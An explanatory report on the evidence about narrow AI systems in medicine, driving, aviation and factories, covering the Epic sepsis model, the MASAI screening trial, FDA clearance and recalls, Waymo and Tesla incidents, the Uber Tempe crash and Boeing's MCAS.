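Few hospitals seem to do such monitoring routinely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists many proposed techniques for detecting drift but few reports of monitoring in operation. A 2025 interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found that people who work with hospital AI commonly encounter drift. Its title suggests that drift may go unattended because no one is clearly responsible for it.

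### Whether narrowness made the failures fixable

Defenders of narrow systems can reply that researchers found these failures because the task was narrow. The history of the Epic model supports much of this. The model gives each patient a number, and the records later show whether the patient met a definition of sepsis, so teams in several states could test a commercial product they had not built. Kamran and colleagues could measure the model's accuracy without the scores that came after a doctor's order. Wong and colleagues could run the old version silently beside the new one and compare them on the same patients.

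The repair also worked. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, the accuracy of version 2 barely changed. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. So version 2 may still get some of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions, but it is clearly better than chance without them.

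What made version 2 better is less clear. All four health systems Wong and colleagues studied had tuned the model, so the researchers could not tell how it would have performed without tuning. The hospitals near Boston had not tuned it and got a similar result per patient, which suggests that some of the improvement came from the new design.

The history gives less support to Relins and Birks' claim that developers can hardly build a narrow system without learning how often it fails. Epic did measure how well version 1 performed, but it used a definition of sepsis tied to what clinicians did, so the figure poorly predicted how the model would perform elsewhere. People outside Epic discovered this only after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

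Not every hospital stopped using version 1 after the discovery. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released version 2, the company reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

There is also little evidence on whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links the Epic model to fewer deaths. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced version 1, and the death rate may have fallen only because the hospital started to notice milder cases.

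Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run such a model silently first, pay for local testing and continued monitoring, and consider tuning it. Small hospitals will find this difficult, because Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning version 2. The two smallest hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied together had about 11,200 encounters in five and a half months, so either one alone would need almost three years to collect enough. They belong to a large group and can use its records, but an independent hospital of the same size would have to tune the model on patients from several years ago or use it as delivered.

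## What trials, recalls and injury reports show about narrow medical devices

The best evidence that a narrow medical AI system can help patients comes from MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program sorted the mammograms into those read by one radiologist and those read by two, and helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

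*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers in each group. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow only after the scan, but others are cancers that the screening missed.

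| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger or more advanced interval cancers (T2 and above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although press accounts reported the ratio of 0.88 in the first row as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference of about 11. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups with this many cases. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

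The trial did establish non-inferiority, which is a weaker result. Under its protocol, the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher in the AI group than in the other group. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20.

Passing that test is still valuable, because the radiologists had less reading to do. At least one radiologist read every scan, so AI could not have cut the number of readings by more than half, but even a much smaller cut would help a screening programme that is short of radiologists.

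The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers, yet the AI group, with 80 more cancers found at screening, had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undetected for two years or more without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm, and only longer follow-up will tell. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

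MASAI tested the program together with the radiologists and the rules for sorting scans. A test of the program alone on stored images could not have shown whether one radiologist with AI misses more cancers than two without it. The result may not hold for another company's program, or for a clinic where the program clears scans that no radiologist has seen.

### Clearance by equivalence

A company does not need a trial like MASAI to sell an AI device in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and only Class III normally requires full clinical testing before sale. Kim (2026) found in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that 16 of 1,247 authorised AI devices were in Class III. The rest were in Class II, which includes both a program that analyses snoring and one that assesses how far a stroke has progressed.

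Most Class II devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The law sets two conditions:

- The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
- It either has the same technological characteristics or, if they differ, is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

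About 96% of the AI devices that Kim counted entered the market through 510(k). A predicate, the earlier device that a new one is compared with, may itself have entered this way, so the comparisons form chains. Kim traces one chain from WRDensity, an AI program that assesses breast density, back through devices without AI to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end.

Equivalence is a reasonable test for a catheter, because a tube of the same width and material will behave in much the same way. But two neural networks can share a design and a purpose while one is much worse than the other. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model from different random starting values for its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

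The 510(k) route usually does not require a maker to try the device on patients and follow what happens to them. But Kim goes too far in writing that it has no testing requirements at all. The FDA can request performance data when the technology differs from the predicate's, and Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues acknowledge in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that the route requires some testing.

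A narrow purpose can even make it easier to avoid such a trial, because a predicate device with the same intended use is easier to find when that use is familiar. Relins and Birks expect a fixed task to lead developers to measure how well their system works. Developers of these devices presumably do measure accuracy on stored data, but the law doesn't require many of them to do more.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Most of those trials measured diagnostic accuracy, and only three had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. In radiology, they found trials for three of 1,059 devices.

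These numbers are minimums. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's files, and their list contains no trial run solely in one country outside the US, so their method appears to miss trials like MASAI. Also, not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. A program that measures kidney volume may only have to measure it correctly. Even so, the true number would have to be more than 200 times the reported one for most devices to have this kind of evidence.

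### Recalls and missing studies

Recalls show what went wrong after clearance, although some may involve only a software correction. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

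Companies recalled 3.4% of the devices within a year of clearance. These early recalls made up about 43% of the recalls, roughly double the share that Lee and colleagues cite for all 510(k) devices.

Part of the early peak could be an artefact, because a device that went on sale in 2023 could not yet have had a late recall. When Lee and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated the chance of a recall at 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year. Problems still seem to appear early, when ordinary staff first use the device on ordinary patients.

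Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for medical specialty, year of clearance and whether the maker was publicly traded. Devices from public companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that public companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

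Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the question with 903 devices, 43 of which had been subject to a recall by August 2024:

| Type of device | Number | Share with a recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on whether there was one | 180 | 7.2% |
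| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In these raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. The last two rows suggest a reason for caution, since a scanner with an AI feature can break in ways that a program cannot, and some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

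The threefold difference in recalls between devices with and without clinical studies shrank in Ren and colleagues' model. For a typical scanner-and-software combination with no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. The margins of error overlap almost completely (1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%). It is still plausible that devices with clinical studies are recalled less often, either because the studies catch faults before sale or because careful companies run more of them, but the evidence is weaker than the threefold difference suggests.

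The most common problem reported for the recalled devices was how people used them, which a company can miss even if it tests its algorithm thoroughly. Twelve of the 43 devices had reports of users not operating them as the maker expected, while 11 had reports of software faults and 10 had reports of wrong or unexpected output.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, covers what happened after the announcement.

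The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events after it. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

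Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the device was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI, and another alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the suits, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records private.

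Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the FDA's database does not record how many operations surgeons performed with the device. If they used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026), which uses the same database for a device without AI, lists the missing count of operations among several reasons not to calculate rates from it. Hospitals also leave many incidents unreported, and publicity can prompt a burst of reports.

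The reports also don't show which part of a device failed. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the location of the instruments, so any fault could lie in a component other than the AI.

Human error can also appear in the database as a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes a blood glucose monitor with 231 malfunction reports, many of which involved mistakes by users, such as one who tested with an expired strip. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors that use AI, likewise told Reuters that it had reviewed 16 reports of missed heart rhythms and found that its device had missed only one. This is Medtronic's own judgment, and the company declined to explain every incident fully.

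The TruDi reports justify an investigation but cannot show that AI injured anyone. Investigators would need the number of operations with and without the AI features, and the system's logs of where it showed the instruments to be. They would also need staff to examine this evidence. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for testing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said that the agency still applies the same rigorous standards and continues to recruit.

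### Use outside the cleared purpose

Off-label use means using a drug or device for a purpose or a patient that the regulator's authorisation does not cover. Kim gives the example of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which scans images for signs of a stroke and alerts a physician to look at the suspicious ones first. Its clearance covers sorting the queue but not diagnosis. However, a doctor who finds that the alerts are usually right may start to treat an alert as a diagnosis, and the lack of an alert as reassurance.

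This is a hypothetical example, and nobody seems to have measured how often doctors use AI devices off-label. Even defining such use is difficult. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the official indications of 60% of 948 AI devices did not mention age. If a hospital uses one of those devices on a two-year-old, it is hard to say whether the use is off-label. *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024) found that many commercial products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use.

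In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied tools trained on adults to children's scans without adapting them. Eighteen reported worse performance. Programs that detect lung nodules found 68% to 100% of them in adults but only 26% to 68% in children. Across all types of task, results were worst in children aged two or younger. The samples were often small and from single hospitals, and some studies used the same children, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, although the direction is consistent.

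A device labelled for use in children may not have been validated on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices with such a label, only 28 of which had a validation dataset that included any children. The makers of another 22 had used data from adults alone, and there was no information about the rest. A doctor who used one of those 22 on a child would be following its intended use, even though it had not been validated for children.

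Doctors in the United States may generally use a cleared device off-label. Kim describes off-label use in medicine as common and often essential, for example for children, because ethical or practical obstacles can rule out trials on them. A doctor can judge an unapproved use of a catheter by comparing the catheter's width and flow rate with the new site in the body. An unapproved use of a drug needs testing because no one can predict all of the drug's effects from its structure. Kim argues that AI is more like the drug, since doctors cannot tell from inspecting a neural network whether it will work on a different kind of patient.

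Responsibility for harm is less clear. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023), a provider can be liable if an unapproved use of a device injures a patient, and a doctor who receives an unusual recommendation from an AI system may face greater liability than one who receives none. Davis, in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), argues that current law does not support the proper use of such devices and that the FDA's non-binding guidance will not be enough. Davis proposes combining formal federal rules with state and private regulation.

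In an American Medical Association survey covered in Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026), doctors ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that groups of healthcare providers were asking the FDA to hold makers of generative AI devices responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

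Makers could prevent some off-label use by having the software enforce its stated limits. Medical scans usually carry the patient's date of birth, so a program that hasn't been validated in children could be built to reject a child's scan. This would not help with the stroke alerts, where the program does what its clearance allows and only the doctor's interpretation changes.

### Why so few devices have good evidence

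The program tested in MASAI is narrow, and so are TruDi and nearly all of the devices with no registered trial. MASAI differs because researchers compared patients with and without the device in ordinary use, then waited two years to count the cancers.

The narrow task made a trial easier because screening involves the same question for every woman, and the answer can later be checked against her diagnosis. Many other radiology devices also answer a fixed question, and their answers can be checked too, so the task cannot explain why so few of them have been tested in a trial.

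The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for MASAI, whereas companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. Those researchers argue that companies have little reason to pay for more trials, since investors reward clearance and insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A trial can only take up such a company's time and perhaps produce an embarrassing result.

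It took more than 100,000 women in the MASAI trial to rule out a 20% rise in an uncommon outcome, so requiring a trial like it for every device would be impractical. Lee and colleagues suggest either testing devices on patients before sale or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would let a useful device reach patients quickly and give its maker a reason to keep collecting data. Kim would consider regulating medical AI as strictly as drugs, or creating a separate centre for it within the FDA.

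The FDA has been moving towards less testing before sale and more monitoring afterwards. This could work well for narrow devices, because hospitals can compare a fixed output with what later happened to the patient, as they did with the sepsis models. But regulators would need to know how often doctors use each device and on which patients, and the database that holds the TruDi reports doesn't include either.

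## Driving, flight and factory systems with a declared operating domain

A program that reads scans will usually analyse any image in the right format, but a driverless taxi can refuse a trip outside its operating domain, the conditions in which it was designed to work. Its makers declare this domain and can build its limits into the software that accepts passengers and plans routes. Other cars on the same roads are also designed for certain conditions, but the driver has to stay within them.

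### How a car knows when to stop

SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the definitions that most of the industry uses. Under them, a domain can include limits on place, time of day, weather, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. An invented example for a small taxi service might read:

- mapped streets in one city with speed limits up to 45 mph, and no freeways
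- day or night, in dry weather or light rain, with at least 150 metres of visibility
- every camera, radar and laser sensor clean and working

The car can rule out freeways before the trip starts by consulting its map, but it has to measure rain and visibility on the way and test its sensors continuously. The map may not show that a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, so the car has to recognise the cones. It does this with the same perception software that the operating domain is meant to keep out of scenes the software can't handle.

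How a car responds when it reaches a limit depends on its level of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, describes the levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, a human has to watch the road at all times. A Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions, but someone in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can't rely on a human to take over, so it has to bring itself to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside or, if that isn't possible, in its lane.

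Stopping takes room. A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and brakes at a constant rate *a* covers this distance:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With a reaction time of half a second and moderately firm braking (3 metres per second squared), a self-driving car needs about 37 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 155 metres from 65 mph. If it first detects fog when it can see only 100 metres ahead, it can stop within that distance at 30 mph on a city street but not at 65 mph on a freeway. Stopping in a freeway lane also creates a hazard.

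The stop can also go wrong on a city street. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over to a safer position would have been sensible. The taxi therefore pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

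Stopping may be safe for one car but unsafe when many cars in a fleet do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sat at intersections where the traffic lights were out. Waymo explained that its cars could cross such intersections but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that the replies were slow.

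### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its analysts estimated how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
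| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

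The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The figures include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, which may explain why the reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, since even a well-driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Unlike the injury reports for medical devices, these figures come with a measure of use, so anyone can calculate a rate. The company did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data behind the results.

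An estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury to compensate. Without that correction, the expected number of these crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction in the rows for serious injuries and airbags, so they may understate the benefit.

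IIHS did an independent comparison using older data, from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers kept only the crash reports that an ordinary driver would probably have made to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

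Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two numbers measure different outcomes in different years, so they don't contradict each other. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, and busier areas usually have more crashes.

Both analyses are evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver within most of their domain. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the gap between Waymo and a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

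The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include, so its best evidence did not apply to the freeways where it was carrying passengers.

### Closed freeway lanes and stopped school buses

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight freeway incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three taxis drove into an active construction zone. In another, police were slowing all freeway traffic when a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake them. According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

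California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the remedy is to keep them off freeways until it has a better solution. Rivers notes that a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year also began with a restriction.

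The strongest practical argument for an enforced domain is that Waymo could withdraw its whole fleet from one type of road through software, without waiting for engineers to teach the cars about every kind of lane closure or for thousands of owners to change their habits. But somebody still had to notice the problem, and at least eleven incidents happened before the restriction. "Freeways" had also been a poor description of what the cars could handle, because a lane closure can change the driving conditions on a freeway within an hour.

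School buses are harder to exclude from an operating domain. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove past. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). It had already updated their software. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update.

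The update may still have helped, because Waymo's fleet was also growing, and more driving means more encounters with buses. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) mentions 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta, and Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Nobody has published how many buses the cars passed correctly, which is needed to work out a failure rate.

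Waymo could not rely on a map to keep its cars away from stopped school buses, because no map shows where a bus will stop next. It could have kept its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, as the Austin school district asked it to do in late 2025, but it declined. Doing so would have meant losing business every school day. The company that sets an enforced domain decides how cautious it is, unless a regulator steps in, as California's did.

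### Autopilot and the driver's judgment

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The owner's manual describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic, but drivers could activate it on other roads.

After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, recommended that carmakers restrict Level 2 driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The cars had maps and satellite positioning, so Tesla could probably have restricted the system by road type.

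*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. NHTSA set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the system was not fully engaged or there was too little information. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

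The investigators then asked how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. They had enough data to answer for 109 frontal crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these incidents, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can look at the road and still be "a million miles away".

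In one of the fatal crashes, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a turning lorry on a rural highway in Virginia. The highway had cross traffic, and Autosteer was not intended for that kind of road. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive limits on where Autopilot would operate, which made it an outlier among its competitors. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

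The evidence shows that many crashes were avoidable, but not whether Autopilot had more or fewer crashes per mile than people driving unaided. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

The remedy in Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA lists "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway" as one of the five problems and gives its remedy as stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs. Another part of the remedy, which made it clearer when Autosteer had switched off, was optional, and drivers could reverse the change.

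NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024 after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, according to *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). When NHTSA ran tests with the cabin camera covered, warnings began at the same point as before the recall. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, had received the update by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure whether the update works.

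The regulator has since turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also needs constant human attention. In March 2026 it began an engineering analysis of whether the system detects when fog, glare or other conditions have reduced visibility, and whether it warns the driver early enough. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal. The disputed component is the one that should recognise when conditions are too bad to continue. A Level 2 system also has to allow time for a person to notice the warning, look up and work out what is happening, and at 65 mph a car travels nearly 90 metres in three seconds.

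### The pedestrian in Tempe

A car can stay within its domain and still meet something that its designers did not provide for. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The weather was dry, and the car was driving itself on a route that Uber had mapped for testing. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data:

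| Seconds before impact | Software's response |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | detects her and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | returns to "other" |
| 1.2 | identifies a bicycle in the car's path, but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |

The sensors worked, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design didn't account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, even though she had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

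Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it was worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began. By rough arithmetic, braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph, assuming the brakes took full effect at once. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

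The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was watching a television show on a phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, which fits the idea of a "moral crumple zone".

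Uber's declared domain covered the street and the weather, but its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as people often do in cities. A tester who checked only whether the car stayed on approved roads would have missed this flaw.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Systems without machine learning can also fail this way. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, a small automatic function with fixed rules, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

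The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. When the nose points up steeply, the engine housings produce extra lift, which makes it easier for the pilot to raise the nose even higher. US rules require the controls to become heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted, and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

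MCAS originally activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to slower flight, where control surfaces have to move further to have the same effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, which left MCAS dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

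Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual on the grounds that it would operate only far outside normal flight. MCAS was intended only for those conditions, but a faulty sensor could activate it just after take-off.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The previous day, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, but they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and reached their destination.

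After this crash, the FAA estimated that up to 15 more could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting the power and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. The crew cut the power, but the plane was flying so fast that the forces on the tail made it extremely hard to move with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

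### What the hazard analysis assumed

Before certification, engineers classify each possible failure by how bad its effects would be. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may occur up to about once in a billion hours, and the design must not let a single fault cause it. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so the design could rely on one sensor.

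That classification rested on Boeing's assumption, which industry guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

The NTSB noted in September 2019 that Boeing had also tested the tail's movement in the simulator without the sensor fault that would cause the activation. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to find one problem among several alarms.

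Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one, because the pilots would fully correct each one before the next began. Indonesian investigators found that the first officer's corrections on the Lion Air flight were too small to do this.

Finally, the analysis did not keep up with changes to the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. FAA staff had seen parts of it separately, and some did not understand how much more powerful it had become.

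Boeing assumed that pilots would catch nearly every error (*m* close to zero in the expected-harm sum), so it underestimated the harm from a false activation. MCAS followed its rules on both flights, and a proof like the one for the collision-avoidance networks could have confirmed that it would.

The repaired version, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes limit the damage it can do, though its purpose is as narrow as before.

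### Factories and the missing record

Learned systems also inspect products, adjust chemical processes and guide robot arms, but there is little public record of their failures. US driverless car companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, while no comparable list of failures exists for factory AI. If an inspection camera misses a cracked part, any resulting recall notice may not mention the camera. A company whose controller wastes a batch of chemicals has good reason not to disclose it. Workplace accident reports usually describe the injury and the machine but often leave out what kind of software was running.

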